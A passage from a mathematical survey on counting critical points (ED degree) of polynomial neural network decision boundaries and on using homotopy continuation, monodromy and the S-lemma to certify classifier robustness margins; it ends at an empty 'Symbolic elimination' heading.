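At the other extreme, let the first hidden layer have at least n units and every later one a single unit. The second layer then receives one number, P(x), which is a polynomial of degree d. Everything after that is a function G of this number alone, of degree d^(s−1). The boundary is the set where G(P(x)) equals some constant. As an equation for P(x), this has d^(s−1) distinct complex roots for generic parameters. Each root r gives a hypersurface P(x) = r, which is the boundary of a network with one hidden layer. No two of these hypersurfaces intersect, so their ED degrees add up to

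D · Σ (d−1)^i, with i from 0 to n − 1.

For a network with two inputs, hidden widths 2, 1 and 1, and a squaring activation, this gives 16. A generic curve of the same degree, 8, has ED degree 64.

Alexandr and colleagues call the exact count for widths in between an open problem in general and compute individual cases numerically. In the table, (3, [3, 2]) means three inputs and hidden layers of three and two units. The two outer columns give the values of the bottleneck and wide formulas for the same n, d and D.

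| Architecture | d | Bottleneck formula | Computed ED degree | Wide formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, [3, 2]) | 2 | 12 | 36 | 52 |
| (3, [3, 2]) | 3 | 63 | 333 | 657 |
| (3, [2, 3]) | 3 | 63 | 81 | 657 |
| (4, [4, 2]) | 2 | 16 | 64 | 160 |
| (4, [4, 3]) | 2 | 16 | 128 | 160 |
| (5, [5, 3]) | 2 | 20 | 260 | 484 |
| (3, [3, 2, 2]) | 2 | 24 | 168 | 456 |
| (3, [3, 3, 2]) | 2 | 24 | 328 | 456 |

The second and third rows have the same layer widths in a different order, but their counts differ by a factor of four. The cylinder argument explains the smaller count. In (3, [2, 3]) the first layer has two units, so the boundary depends on only two directions in the input space. After a rotation, it is a cylinder over the boundary of a network with two inputs and hidden widths 2 and 3. Both hidden layers have at least two units, so the wide formula applies with n = 2 and gives 9 · (1 + 8) = 81.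 A narrow later layer restricts how the features combine but does not reduce the input dimension in this way.

For the same reason, the bottleneck formula is a lower bound only when the first layer has at least n units, although Alexandr and colleagues describe it as a lower bound for every network of a given depth. If the first layer has a single unit, the boundary consists of D parallel hyperplanes with one critical point each. For three inputs and two layers of cubes, this gives 9 critical points, well below the formula's 63.

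All eight computed values fit a single pattern. For two hidden layers of widths h₁ and h₂, with m = min(n, h₁), it is

Σ d²(d−1)^(k−1) · [Σ C(k−1, j) d^j], with k from 1 to m and j from 0 to h₂ − 1,

where C(k−1, j) is the binomial coefficient, which is zero when j exceeds k − 1. For (3, [3, 2]) with squares, the three terms are 4, 12 and 20, which add up to 36. If h₂ = 1, the inner sum is 1 and the bottleneck formula comes out. If h₂ is at least m, the binomial theorem turns the inner sum into (1 + d)^(k−1), and the result is the wide formula, because (d−1)(d+1) = d² − 1 = D − 1.

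For more layers, the calculation works backwards from the last hidden layer, starting with c_k = d(d−1)^(k−1) for k up to that layer's width. At each earlier layer, the new c_k is the sum over i of C(k−1, i−1) d^i (d−1)^(k−i) times the old c_i, where k runs up to that layer's width and i up to the width of the layer after it. The ED degree is the sum of the final c_k for k up to m. This gives 168 and 328 for the two networks with three hidden layers. The pattern agrees with eight computations and two theorems, which is good evidence for it but not a proof.

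Low dimension alone does not explain why a narrow later layer lowers the count. Alexandr and colleagues attribute the drop to dimension, because the boundaries that such an architecture can produce fill only a small part of the space of all polynomials of degree D. But the boundaries of a shallow cubic network with architecture (4, 4, 2) depend on at most 21 independent numbers, while a cubic polynomial in four variables has 35 coefficients, and the network's ED degree is still 45, the full value for a generic cubic.

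The count drops because the boundary is singular at infinity. To attain the full count, a hypersurface must also be smooth at infinity, in the directions in which it extends without bound. In (3, [3, 2]) with squares, the terms of highest degree in B are a₁q₁² + a₂q₂², where q₁ and q₂ are quadratic forms in three variables, one for each unit of the second layer. These two forms are both zero in four complex directions. The gradient of a₁q₁² + a₂q₂² is also zero there, so the boundary has four singular points at infinity. The count falls from 52 to 36, a loss of four for each singular point. With cubes there are nine such points, and the loss of 324 is 36 for each. A standard formula in singularity theory gives the same losses per point, four for squares and 36 for cubes. If the second layer has three units, there is in general no direction in which all three forms are zero, so the full count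 of 52 returns.

### Counting from the monomials

Another way to improve on Bézout's bound is to look at which monomials occur in the equations. The Newton polytope of a polynomial is the convex hull of its exponent vectors. The mixed volume, computed from the Newton polytopes of all the equations in a system, bounds the number of isolated solutions with no zero coordinate.

*The Algebraic Degree of Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (Lindberg, Monin and Rose, 2023) gives an example of how much this can matter. The problem is to minimise a linear function of n variables subject to one equation, in which the first variable occurs only as a cube, the last only to the first power and the others only as squares. With ten variables, Bézout's bound on the number of critical points is 2,304. A sharper bound by Nie and Ranestad, which also uses only the degrees, is 1,536. Solving the equations one after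 another shows that the true number is 2, which the mixed volume gives exactly.

*Euclidean Distance Degree and Mixed Volume* (Breiding, Sottile and Woodcock, 2020) proves the corresponding result for distances. If a polynomial has a constant term, the ED degree of its zero set is at most the mixed volume of the critical system, and the two are equal if the coefficients are generic for the given monomials. For example, the curve x₁²x₂² − 3x₁² − 3x₂² + 5 = 0 has ED degree 12, while a generic curve of degree 4 has ED degree 16. For the test point (0.025, 0.2), all 12 critical points on the first curve are real.

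The result matters for computation because a solver's work depends on the number of paths it follows. Breiding and colleagues point out that, with generic coefficients, one can choose the starting system so that every path leads to a solution.

But the coefficients of a network's boundary are not generic in this sense. For the cubic (3, 2, 2) network, expanding the two cubes normally produces every monomial of degree up to 3 in three variables, so the mixed volume is 21, the same as for an arbitrary cubic. The ED degree is only 9, because the coefficients satisfy relations that the list of monomials does not show. In this case, rotating the coordinates first reveals the simpler structure by removing the third variable from B. For narrow later layers, no such rotation is available in general.

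### What the ED degree implies about cost

The ED degree is the number of candidates a solver must find if it computes every complex critical point. Lindberg and colleagues wrote in 2023 that computing all the complex points was the only way to prove that one had every smooth critical point, even if only the real ones are of interest. For methods that do this, the ED degree is a lower bound on the work, and a poorly chosen starting system can add paths that don't end at a critical point.

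Certification requires only a proof that no critical point lies within distance ε, so the critical points don't all have to be found. In the example network, the relaxation used bounds on slope and curvature to certify every radius up to 0.102 without finding any critical points.

The exact nearest point can be easy to find even when the ED degree is enormous. Draisma and colleagues discuss the set of s × t matrices, with s ≤ t, whose rank is at most r. This set has as many critical points as there are ways to choose r things out of s, which is about 10^29 for 100 × 100 matrices and rank 50. Yet we can find the nearest matrix directly by computing the singular value decomposition, which takes a fraction of a second at this size, then keeping the 50 largest singular values and setting the rest to zero. The other critical points come from keeping a different set of 50, and we don't need to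 compute them.

Polynomial networks offer a similar shortcut. In the bottleneck architecture with an odd activation degree d, the boundary consists of d^(s−1) hypersurfaces P(x) = r, and the ED degree counts the critical points on all of them. Only one of these hypersurfaces contains real inputs, because every real number has exactly one real d-th root, so working back from the output gives a single real r. With d = 3 and three hidden layers, the ED degree is nine times that of this one hypersurface, and a verifier that exploits the structure can ignore the other eight.

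## Quadratic networks: a case solved completely

For a network with one hidden layer and squaring activations, the difference B between two scores is a quadratic polynomial, and the critical system reduces to one equation in the multiplier λ. The degree of this equation gives the ED degree for almost every choice of weights, generic or not. One root gives the nearest boundary point, so a verifier needs only that root.

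### One equation for the multiplier

Write B(x) = x·Ax + b·x + c, where A is a symmetric n × n matrix, b a vector and c a number. In the example network, A has the rows (−8, −1) and (−1, 3), b is (−6, −2) and c is 0. The gradient of B is 2Ax + b, so stationarity becomes

(I + 2λA)x = ξ − λb,

where I is the identity matrix. For a fixed λ, this is a linear system in x.

In suitable coordinates, the system falls apart into separate equations. A real symmetric matrix has n perpendicular eigenvectors, directions in which it only stretches or flips, and the stretching factors σ₁, …, σ_n are its eigenvalues. Rotate the axes onto the eigenvectors, then complete the square in every coordinate whose eigenvalue is not zero. This removes the linear terms in those coordinates. A further rotation among the remaining coordinates collects their linear terms into a single one, vy₀. The result is

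B = S + vy₀ + Σ σ_i y_i²,

where S and v are numbers and the sum runs over the nonzero eigenvalues. Rotations and shifts preserve distances, so the nearest-point problem has not changed. If v = 0, then S is the value of B at the centre of the boundary, which is 1 for the example network.

Let p₀ and p_i be the coordinates of the test point in the new system. Stationarity now gives y₀ = p₀ − λv and y_i = p_i/(1 + 2λσ_i). Inserting these into B = 0 leaves one equation with one unknown:

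E(λ) = S + vp₀ − λv² + Σ σ_i p_i²/(1 + 2λσ_i)² = 0.

For the example's test point (−3, 0), clearing denominators gives 5000λ⁴ + 1000λ³ − 1100λ² − 350λ − 27 = 0. Its roots, −0.396, −0.167, −0.157 and 0.520, are the multipliers of the four critical points found earlier.

### Counting the roots

Let r be the number of distinct nonzero eigenvalues. Terms with the same eigenvalue share a denominator, so multiplying E by r squared factors, of total degree 2r, turns it into a polynomial. The degree of that polynomial depends on how E behaves when λ is large and all the fractions are close to zero:

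- If v ≠ 0, E grows like −λv², and the degree is 2r + 1.
- If v = 0 and S ≠ 0, E approaches S, and the degree is 2r.
- If v = 0 and S = 0, only the fractions are left. Their sum shrinks like 1/λ², and the degree is 2r − 2.

For a generic test point, the roots are distinct and each gives one critical point, so these degrees are ED degrees. This is Theorem 4.6 of Alexandr and colleagues, who distinguish the cases by the ranks of two matrices, A and M. The matrix M holds all the coefficients of B, with A in the upper left block, b/2 in the last row and column, and c in the corner. In the new coordinates, M consists of the nonzero eigenvalues on the diagonal and a block with the entries 0, v/2, v/2 and S. The rank of M therefore exceeds that of A by 2 if v ≠ 0, by 1 if only S is nonzero, and by 0 if both are zero.

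A generic network with at least as many hidden units as inputs has n distinct nonzero eigenvalues, v = 0 and S ≠ 0, so its ED degree is 2n, which agrees with the general formula. The curves in the plane cover all the cases.

| Boundary | Example | rank A | rank M | r | ED degree by the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipse | x₁² + 2x₂² = 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Hyperbola | x₁² − x₂² = 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
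| Parabola | x₁² = x₂ | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Circle | x₁² + x₂² = 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Crossing lines | x₁x₂ = 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Parallel lines | x₁² = 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Double line | x₁² = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The count is easy to check for the two pairs of lines, since each line has one foot of a perpendicular. The double line is an exception missing from the theorem. As a set of points it is an ordinary line, with ED degree 1, but the gradient of x₁² is zero everywhere on it, so the critical system has no solution there.

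Work on projections that had nothing to do with neural networks supports the odd values. *Projection onto the parabola* (2025) reduces the problem to a cubic, which matches the value 3. *Real roots of real cubics and optimization* (2023) also obtains a cubic for a paraboloid of revolution in every dimension, because all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal, so r is 1. A hyperbolic paraboloid, which is saddle-shaped, has two distinct nonzero eigenvalues and a linear term, so the theorem predicts 5. *Projecting onto rectangular hyperbolic paraboloids in Hilbert space* (2022) derives an equation of degree five.

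### Where the count drops

The parameter discriminant is the set of network parameters at which the ED degree falls below its generic value. For quadratic networks with h ≥ n, the generic value is 2n, and the discriminant consists of the parameters for which det A = 0, det M = 0, or A has a repeated eigenvalue.

The critical points disappear in different ways. When a hyperbola deforms into two crossing lines, det M and S both approach zero. Two of the roots λ go to plus and minus infinity (or to infinity in imaginary directions), and their critical points move to the crossing point, where they no longer count because it is singular. When an ellipse stretches into a parabola, det A approaches zero and one critical point goes to infinity with the far end of the ellipse. When an ellipse turns into a circle, two complex critical points go to infinity.

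Repeated eigenvalues are rarer than the other two conditions. A 2 × 2 symmetric matrix has a repeated eigenvalue when (A₁₁ − A₂₂)² + 4A₁₂² = 0. For real entries, a sum of two squares is zero only if both squares are zero, so this equation imposes two conditions, A₁₁ = A₂₂ and A₁₂ = 0. In the six-dimensional space of coefficients of plane quadratics, the parabolas and the singular curves form five-dimensional sets, while the circles form a four-dimensional one. A training run traces a path through this space that can easily cross a five-dimensional set but would hit the circles only by coincidence. The same holds for more inputs, since a repeated eigenvalue always requires two conditions in a real symmetric matrix.

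The coefficients of a network are not free to take all these values, however. If h = n, M factors as NᵀΔN, where Δ is diagonal with the output differences α₁, …, α_n and β as its entries, and N contains the weights and biases of the first layer. Taking determinants gives

det M = β · det A.

The example network has β = 1, and both of its determinants are −25. The identity means that det A cannot vanish without det M. Alexandr and colleagues describe how the boundary of a (2, 2, 2) network becomes a parabola when det A is zero and det M is not, but this cannot happen. If det A = 0, then either one hidden unit contributes nothing to B or the two weight vectors are parallel. In both cases B depends on a single direction in the plane, which allows parallel lines but no parabola. A third hidden unit makes parabolas possible, for example

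x₁² + ½(x₂ + 1)² − ½x₂² − ½ = x₁² + x₂.

Networks with fewer hidden units than inputs need a different criterion. Their matrix A has rank below n for every choice of parameters, so det A is always zero, and the product of polynomials that Alexandr and colleagues use to define the discriminant vanishes everywhere. The generic ED degree is then 2h, and the three conditions make sense only when A and M are restricted to the span of the weight vectors.

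### Training towards a lower count

Alexandr and colleagues suggest adding a penalty based on the discriminant, such as a multiple of (det M)², to the training loss to push the network towards boundaries with a lower ED degree. They tried this on XOR data, in which the class depends on whether the two inputs have the same sign. Without the penalty, the boundary of the trained quadratic network is a hyperbola with ED degree 4. With a penalty of weight 0.1, the boundary moves towards the crossing lines x₁x₂ = 0, which have ED degree 2.

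This is a favourable test, because the penalty pushes the boundary towards two straight lines, and the ideal boundary for XOR data is already the two axes. The experiment compares the shapes of two boundaries in the plane, but it doesn't report accuracy or verification time or test a larger network. On data best separated by a closed or curved boundary, forcing the boundary into two straight lines could reduce accuracy considerably.

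A hyperbola that is very close to a pair of crossing lines still has ED degree 4. For example, x₁x₂ = 0.0001 is hard to tell from the axes in a plot, but for the test point (1, 0.5) it has two more critical points than the axes do. They lie near (0.007, 0.014) and (−0.007, −0.014), with multipliers near 71 and −71. A solver still has to follow four paths, two of which end at solutions with these large multipliers. A penalty of finite weight will usually leave det M small but nonzero, so it may make the problem numerically harder instead of smaller.

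In a (2, 2, 2) network, det M = β · det A, so setting the two output biases equal makes det M exactly zero without any penalty. This is simpler than using the penalty, which can also be reduced by changes that do not help. For example, halving both scores divides det M by 8 but leaves the boundary where it was.

A lower ED degree may not save time at this scale. On quadratic networks with eight inputs, the verifier of Alexandr and colleagues averaged between 0.03 and 0.06 seconds per test point. It was slower with six hidden units, where the generic ED degree is 12, than with ten, where it is 16.

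The penalty pushes the network towards boundaries with singular points, and solving the critical system does not find those points. If the boundary is two crossing lines, the nearest point is still found unless the test point is the crossing itself, because the foot of the perpendicular to one of the lines is closer than the crossing. In networks of higher degree, the nearest point can be singular and therefore missed.

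### The nearest point without the other candidates

A quadratic network has at most 2n isolated critical points per rival class, but one can find the nearest without computing the rest. Consider the values of λ for which every factor 1 + 2λσ_i is positive. They form an interval around zero. For each of them, the function

‖x − ξ‖² + 2λB(x)

is strictly convex, with a single lowest point, and that point is the solution x(λ) of the stationarity equation. Suppose that x(λ) lies on the boundary. Every other boundary point also has B = 0, so there the function equals the squared distance from ξ, which cannot be below its lowest value. Hence x(λ) is the nearest boundary point. A root of E in this interval settles the matter, whatever the other roots are.

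In the example, the eigenvalues are about 3.090 and −8.090, and the interval runs from −0.1618 to 0.0618. Of the four multipliers at (−3, 0), only −0.157 lies in this interval. It corresponds to the point at distance 2.128, which is indeed the nearest.

This root is easy to find because E decreases throughout the interval, as term-by-term differentiation shows. There is therefore at most one root, and bisection or Newton's method will converge to it. *Projections onto hyperbolas or bilinear constraint sets in Hilbert spaces* (2021) proves the corresponding statement for sets of hyperbolic type, where the optimal multiplier is the only root between −1 and 1 in that paper's scaling. The degree-five equation for the hyperbolic paraboloid likewise has a unique solution in this range. For ellipsoids, *Identification of simple reaction coordinates from complex dynamics* (2016), a paper on molecular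 simulation, uses Newton's method on a single equation in the multiplier. Because it projects many points onto the same ellipsoid, it does what work it can on the matrix in advance. A verifier can do the same, since A does not depend on the test point. A ten-class image classifier has 45 pairs of classes, so the verifier computes the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of 45 matrices of size 784 × 784 once. After that, each test image requires nine one-dimensional searches.

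The search can fail for exceptional test points. If ξ lies on an axis of symmetry of the boundary, the corresponding p_i is zero, its fraction drops out of E, and the interval may contain no root. If it contains none, the right multiplier is an endpoint of the interval, and several boundary points are equally near ξ. In the plane, these points are mirror images of one another. *Projecting onto rectangular hyperbolic paraboloids in Hilbert space* treats such cases separately. The test point (−3, 0) lies only 0.034 from an axis of the hyperbola, which is why its two best candidates, at 2.128 and 2.160, are so close.

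### The S-lemma and its conditions

This method is based on the S-lemma, which Yakubovich proved in 1971. Let f and g be quadratic functions, and suppose that g is negative somewhere. Then f ≥ 0 wherever g ≤ 0 if and only if there is a number μ ≥ 0 such that f + μg ≥ 0 everywhere. The "if" direction is immediate. The converse is surprising because it guarantees a suitable μ even when neither function is convex.

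To certify a radius ε, suppose that B is positive at ξ and take g(x) = ‖x − ξ‖² − ε², which is negative at ξ itself. The condition of the lemma therefore holds for every network and every test point. It follows that B is at least t throughout the ball of radius ε if and only if some μ ≥ 0 satisfies

B(x) − t + μ(‖x − ξ‖² − ε²) ≥ 0 for all x.

A quadratic function is nonnegative everywhere exactly when its coefficient matrix, arranged like M, has no negative eigenvalue. Finding the largest such t is therefore a semidefinite program, a problem of minimising or maximising a linear function while requiring that a matrix have no negative eigenvalues. Here the matrix has n + 1 rows, and the only unknowns are t and μ. Standard algorithms solve such programs to any chosen accuracy in polynomial time. The prediction is robust at radius ε if and only if the largest t is positive.

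Computing the margin itself requires a version of the lemma with g = 0 in place of g ≤ 0 and a multiplier of either sign. In *S-Lemma with Equality and Its Applications*, Xia, Wang and Sheu (2014) explain that this version is harder and show that, when g takes both positive and negative values, it can fail only if g is linear and f has exactly one negative eigenvalue. In the margin problem, f is a squared distance minus a constant and has no negative eigenvalue, so this exception never arises. The lemma therefore applies whenever B takes both signs, meaning that each of the two classes wins somewhere. If B does not change sign, the boundary is either empty or the flat set where B reaches its minimum or maximum, and the nearest point on that set can be computed with linear algebra.

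This kind of problem, with a quadratic objective and one quadratic constraint, is called the generalised trust-region subproblem. It is related to the problem that trust-region methods solve at each step. *Strong Duality for Generalized Trust Region Subproblem* (2014) extends the S-lemma to constraints that keep a quadratic function between two bounds. For large problems, *SOCP Reformulation for the Generalized Trust Region Subproblem* (2016) replaces the matrix condition with second-order cone constraints, which require less computation.

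The multiplier also gives a certificate that is easy to check. For the test point (−3, 0), take λ = −0.155, a rounded value. Then

‖x − ξ‖² − 0.31·B(x) = 3.48x₁² + 0.62x₁x₂ + 0.07x₂² + 7.86x₁ + 0.62x₂ + 9,

and completing the square shows that the right-hand side is never below 4.523. At any input where the first class wins or ties, B is at least zero, so the squared distance from ξ is at least 4.523 and the distance at least 2.126. This proves the radius 2.12. An inaccurate multiplier only weakens the bound, whereas a missing entry in a list of critical points can produce a false certificate.

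The same convexity can help with training. *Adversarial Training of Two-Layer Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization* (2024) formulates the training of two-layer polynomial networks against worst-case perturbations as a semidefinite program, which can be solved to global optimality in polynomial time.

The equivalence in the S-lemma generally fails with more than one quadratic constraint. For several convex constraints, *Trust-Region Problems with Linear Inequality Constraints* (2013) cites an approximate version, which only estimates the gap between the problem and its semidefinite relaxation. The failure affects the distance to one particular class, but not the margin of a classifier with many classes, because the margin can be found by solving a separate problem with one constraint for each rival class.

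The method also requires B to be quadratic. With cubic activations, or two hidden layers of squared activations, the stationarity condition is no longer linear in x for fixed λ, and the curvature of B varies with x. There may be no multiplier that makes the function above convex everywhere, so an exact verifier has to search for the critical points directly.

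## Finding every solution: homotopy continuation and elimination

Homotopy continuation solves a system of polynomial equations by starting from another system whose solutions we know and gradually changing its coefficients until it becomes the system we want to solve. The known solutions move as the coefficients change, and the ends of their paths are the solutions we want. Alexandr and colleagues use this method in their verifier because in theory it finds every isolated complex solution. The exact alternative is symbolic elimination, which combines the equations until one of them contains a single unknown, but it works only for small networks.

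### Start system, target system and a random constant

Let F be the target system and G a start system with at least as many solutions. Alexandr and colleagues connect the two by

H(x, t) = γ(1 − t)G(x) + tF(x),

where t runs from 0 to 1 and γ is a random complex constant. (The letter is standard and has nothing to do with the margin.) At t = 0 the solutions of H = 0 are those of G, and at t = 1 they are those of F.

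Their illustration is the cubic x³ − 4x² + 8x − 8 = 0, with the start system x³ − 1 = 0. The start system has the roots 1 and −½ ± (√3/2)i. The target factors as (x − 2)(x² − 2x + 4), so its roots are 2 and 1 ± √3i. With γ = 1, the equation in between is

x³ − 4tx² + 8tx − 7t − 1 = 0.

Its discriminant is negative for every t from 0 to 1, so it has one real root and a complex conjugate pair, and no two roots meet. The real root moves from 1 to 2, and the other two move to 1 ± i√3.

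The choice γ = 1 does not always work. Going from x² − 1 = 0 to x² + 1 = 0 with γ = 1 gives x² = 1 − 2t. The two roots move towards each other along the real line and collide at zero when t = ½. A numerical method breaks down at the collision, and afterwards there is no way to tell which root is which. With γ = i, the roots travel along the unit circle, one from 1 to i and the other from −1 to −i, and always stay 2 apart.

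Dividing H by γ(1 − t) gives G + sF, where s = t/(γ(1 − t)). As t goes from 0 to 1, s moves from 0 to infinity along a ray in the complex plane whose direction depends only on the angle of γ. The roots of G + sF collide or escape to infinity at only finitely many values of s, because these values solve a polynomial equation. Each value rules out one direction, so a random angle avoids them all with probability one. For the cubic, the only bad angles of γ are 180° and about ±145°. *Exact Bivariate Polynomial Factorization in Q by Approximation of Roots* (2010) uses this "gamma trick", which an earlier work introduced, with a random angle.

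The same reasoning covers systems with many unknowns and more general changes of coefficients. *Numerical Nonlinear Algebra* (Bates, Breiding and colleagues, 2023) states the underlying result, the Parameter Continuation Theorem of Morgan and Sommese. The coefficients at which solutions collide or disappear form a set at least two real dimensions smaller than the space of all complex coefficients. A typical path misses such a set, just as a typical curve in the plane misses a given point. If the path avoids the set except perhaps at its end, the limits of the moving solutions include every isolated solution of the target system.

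### Following one path

Along a path x(t), the value of H stays zero, so its derivative with respect to t is zero too. The chain rule then gives the path equation, also called the Davidenko equation:

dx/dt = −(∂H/∂x)⁻¹ ∂H/∂t.

For a system, ∂H/∂x is the matrix of partial derivatives, which is invertible as long as no solutions collide.

A solver takes a short step along the tangent and then corrects the result with Newton's method. In the cubic example with γ = 1, the path that starts at x = 1 has slope 1 there, so a step of 0.1 in t predicts x = 1.1. The true root at t = 0.1 is 1.09235 to five decimals. One Newton step gives 1.09239, and a second gives the root correct to eight decimals. Once the approximation is close enough, each Newton step roughly doubles the number of correct digits. If Newton's method does not converge, the solver goes back and tries a shorter step.

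Without the corrections, the tangent steps would drift further and further from the path. Newton's method pulls the approximation back using the equation H = 0, which does not depend on earlier errors.

The random constant gives no protection at t = 1, where the system is the one we have to solve. *Homotopy Iterators* (2025) illustrates what can go wrong there: a path can go to infinity, two paths can end at the same point, or a path can end at a solution that is not isolated. All three happen with critical systems:

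- Paths go to infinity when the start system has more solutions than the target. They correspond to no critical point, and the solver discards them.
- Two paths meet when the test point lies on the ED discriminant, the set of test points at which critical points merge. In the example network, the point (−2, 0) is one of these. Two of its four critical points coincide at (−0.8, 0.4), at distance 1.265. The nearest boundary point, at distance 1.226, is a separate solution and causes no difficulty.
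- Solutions are not isolated when, for example, the test point is the centre of a circular boundary.

Near the end of a difficult path, solvers switch to an endgame, which estimates the path's limit from its behaviour shortly before t = 1. Research on endgames continues, for instance in *Spiral Endgames for Computing Singular Endpoints of Homotopy Paths* (2026).

### The certification algorithm

Alexandr and colleagues combine these steps in their Algorithm 1. It takes a network, a test point ξ and a radius ε, and first evaluates the network to find the predicted class c. Then it loops over the other classes. For each rival j it

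1. sets B = f_c − f_j and writes down the critical system,
2. follows all paths from a start system to this system,
3. keeps the real endpoints, in practice those with imaginary parts below a small tolerance, and
4. computes their distances from ξ.

The margin is the smallest distance over all rivals. The algorithm certifies the input if the margin exceeds ε. If no rival has a real endpoint, the margin keeps its initial value, infinity.

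The radius ε appears only in the last comparison, so one run gives the answer for every radius for that input. A method that decides one radius at a time has to run repeatedly to locate the margin. The paths are independent, so a computer can follow as many at once as it has processors. The implementation uses the Julia package HomotopyContinuation.jl.

### How many paths to follow

The simplest start system replaces each equation of degree d with one like x_i^d = 1. Its solutions are all combinations of roots of unity, and their number is the Bézout bound. Bates and colleagues call this the total degree homotopy. It follows d^(n+1) paths for a shallow network with n inputs. For a cubic network with eight inputs and a wide hidden layer, only 765 of the 19,683 paths lead to critical points.

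Most of this waste comes from the way we wrote the equations. In x − ξ + λ∇B(x) = 0, the unknown λ multiplies the gradient and raises the degree from d − 1 to d. We can divide by λ and write μ for 1/λ:

∇B(x) + μ(x − ξ) = 0.

Now μ multiplies only a linear term, and for d ≥ 3 the equation has degree d − 1. Bates and colleagues write their nearest-point example in this form and get 36 paths for 12 solutions, while the other form would give 64 paths. For the cubic network, the new count is 3 · 2⁸ = 768, three more than the ED degree. The rewritten system has the same solutions if the boundary is smooth. If it is not, isolated singular points appear as additional solutions with μ = 0. These solutions are useful because the nearest boundary point may be singular, but they are always degenerate, and computing them requires an endgame.

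The polyhedral homotopy of Huber and Sturmfels takes account of which monomials occur. It multiplies each monomial by a power of t, with exponents chosen at random. When t is close to zero, the terms have very different sizes, and along each path only two terms in each equation matter. The solver solves these two-term equations directly and follows their solutions to t = 1. Bates and colleagues work through a pair of equations of degrees 4 and 3, whose Bézout bound is 12. One group of paths starts from the four solutions of y₁² = 3 and 5y₁y₂² = 1, and a second group starts from a similar pair. Together they make eight paths, which equals the number of solutions of the system.

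In general, the number of paths is the mixed volume, which equals the ED degree if the coefficients of B are generic for its monomials. The mixed volume is the same for both ways of writing the critical system. However, the solver also has to find all the relevant pairs of terms, which is itself a hard combinatorial problem, and follow the paths in two stages, first to a system with random coefficients and then to the actual one. *A polyhedral homotopy algorithm for computing critical points of polynomial programs* (2023) avoids the combinatorial search for a class of optimisation problems by writing down the start system explicitly. In the paper's experiments, this method was always faster than standard solvers and found all the critical points in cases where they failed.

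The table compares the number of paths for four generic two-class networks with eight or five inputs.

| Network | Total degree, λ∇B | Total degree, μ(x − ξ) | Polyhedral | ED degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 8, 2), cubes | 19,683 | 768 | 765 | 765 |
| (8, 6, 2), cubes | 19,683 | 768 | 765 | 189 |
| (8, [8, 8]), squares | 262,144 | 26,244 | 13,120 | 13,120 |
| (5, [5, 3]), squares | 4,096 | 972 | 484 | 260 |

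In the second and fourth rows, even the polyhedral homotopy follows too many paths, because a narrow layer lowers the ED degree without removing any monomials. Alexandr and colleagues describe a start system with the same monomials as the target, which would explain why their verifier was no faster on cubic networks with six hidden units than on those with ten, although the ED degree is four times smaller with six. Rotating the coordinates helps when the first layer is narrow. It turns the second network into one with six inputs, and the rewritten system needs 3 · 2⁶ = 192 paths to find its 189 critical points.

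### Monodromy: from one solution to all of them

No rotation helps when a later layer is narrow, as in the last row of the table. Another method, monodromy, needs no bound on the number of solutions. It starts from a single solution and follows it as the coefficients move around a closed loop. When the coefficients return to their starting values, the path may end at a different solution.

The equation x² = a shows how this happens. Suppose a starts at 1 and goes once around the unit circle, so that a = e^(iθ) with θ running from 0 to 2π. The root that starts at x = 1 is e^(iθ/2), which goes only halfway around the circle and ends at −1, the other root.

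Monodromy needs one solution to start from. This is easy to get for critical systems, because one can choose the solution first and then construct a problem that fits it, using only arithmetic. Alexandr and colleagues choose a point x₀, a multiplier λ₀ and the network's weights at random, all complex, and then choose an output bias that makes B(x₀) = 0. In the notation used here, x₀ is then critical for the test point ξ₀ = x₀ + λ₀∇B(x₀).

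According to *Homotopy techniques for analytic combinatorics in several variables* (2022), loops can reach every solution if the set of all pairs of a problem and one of its solutions is irreducible, meaning that it is not a union of two smaller solution sets of polynomial equations. The construction of the seed proves this for networks, because every pair comes from exactly one free choice of x, λ, the weights and the remaining biases. The set of pairs is therefore irreducible, as the space of those choices is.

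This argument requires the weights to move along with the test point. If only the test point moves, a solution cannot leave its component of the boundary. For the network with two inputs and hidden widths 2, 1 and 1, the boundary consists of four conics with four critical points each. Starting from one seed, moving only the test point around loops would find 4 of the 16 critical points. Alexandr and colleagues vary the weights in computations for small attention modules. They report that tracking as many paths as a generic cubic requires was unreliable in these computations, because most paths diverged and the solver lost valid solutions.

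Monodromy, however, does not show when it has found every solution. The usual rule is to stop after several loops without a new one. If we know the ED degree from a formula, we can stop when the list reaches that number, but otherwise the number found is only a lower bound. Each loop also follows all known solutions again, so the total number of paths exceeds the number of solutions. *96120* (2019), which computes the degree of a family of cubic surfaces, therefore recommends monodromy when there are far fewer solutions than the Bézout bound.

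### Many inputs, one network

Algorithm 1 as stated solves the critical system from scratch for every input. A user who wants to certify many inputs against one network can save computation by solving the system once, for a random test point u₀, and starting from those solutions for every other test point. This is a parameter homotopy, in which the network stays fixed and the test point moves from u₀ to ξ. It follows only as many paths as the ED degree, regardless of how the first solutions were found.

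For 1,000 inputs to the cubic network with input dimension eight and eight hidden units, the simplest total degree homotopy would follow about 19.7 million paths. A parameter homotopy follows 19,683 paths in the first solve and 765 for each input, or about 785,000 in total. This is about half as many as the polyhedral homotopy, which follows 765 paths in each of its two stages for every input. The reduction is larger for networks with narrow layers. With six hidden units, for example, each new input needs 189 paths.

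The starting test point u₀ should be complex. All four critical points of the example network are real at (−3, 0), but only two are real at (0, 1). If the test point moves in a straight line from (−3, 0) to (0, 1), two real critical points must therefore merge on the way, which happens near (−2.43, 0.19). A solver following the paths runs into this collision. If u₀ is a random complex point, the straight line from it to any given real test point avoids all collisions before its end with probability one.

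Alexandr and colleagues used a parameter homotopy to map the number of real critical points around an attention module with four inputs and ED degree 17. They sampled 15,000 test points in a plane and followed 17 paths to each, 255,000 in all. They describe the starting point as real, which can make paths collide because the number of real critical points varies across the plane.

The weights can also be treated as parameters. The complete set of solutions for one random complex network then provides starting points for every network of the same architecture and every pair of classes, so the verifier can reuse it after retraining. If the trained weights have a lower ED degree than generic ones, some paths diverge or end at singular points, but the theorem still guarantees that the others reach every isolated critical point.

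### Symbolic elimination

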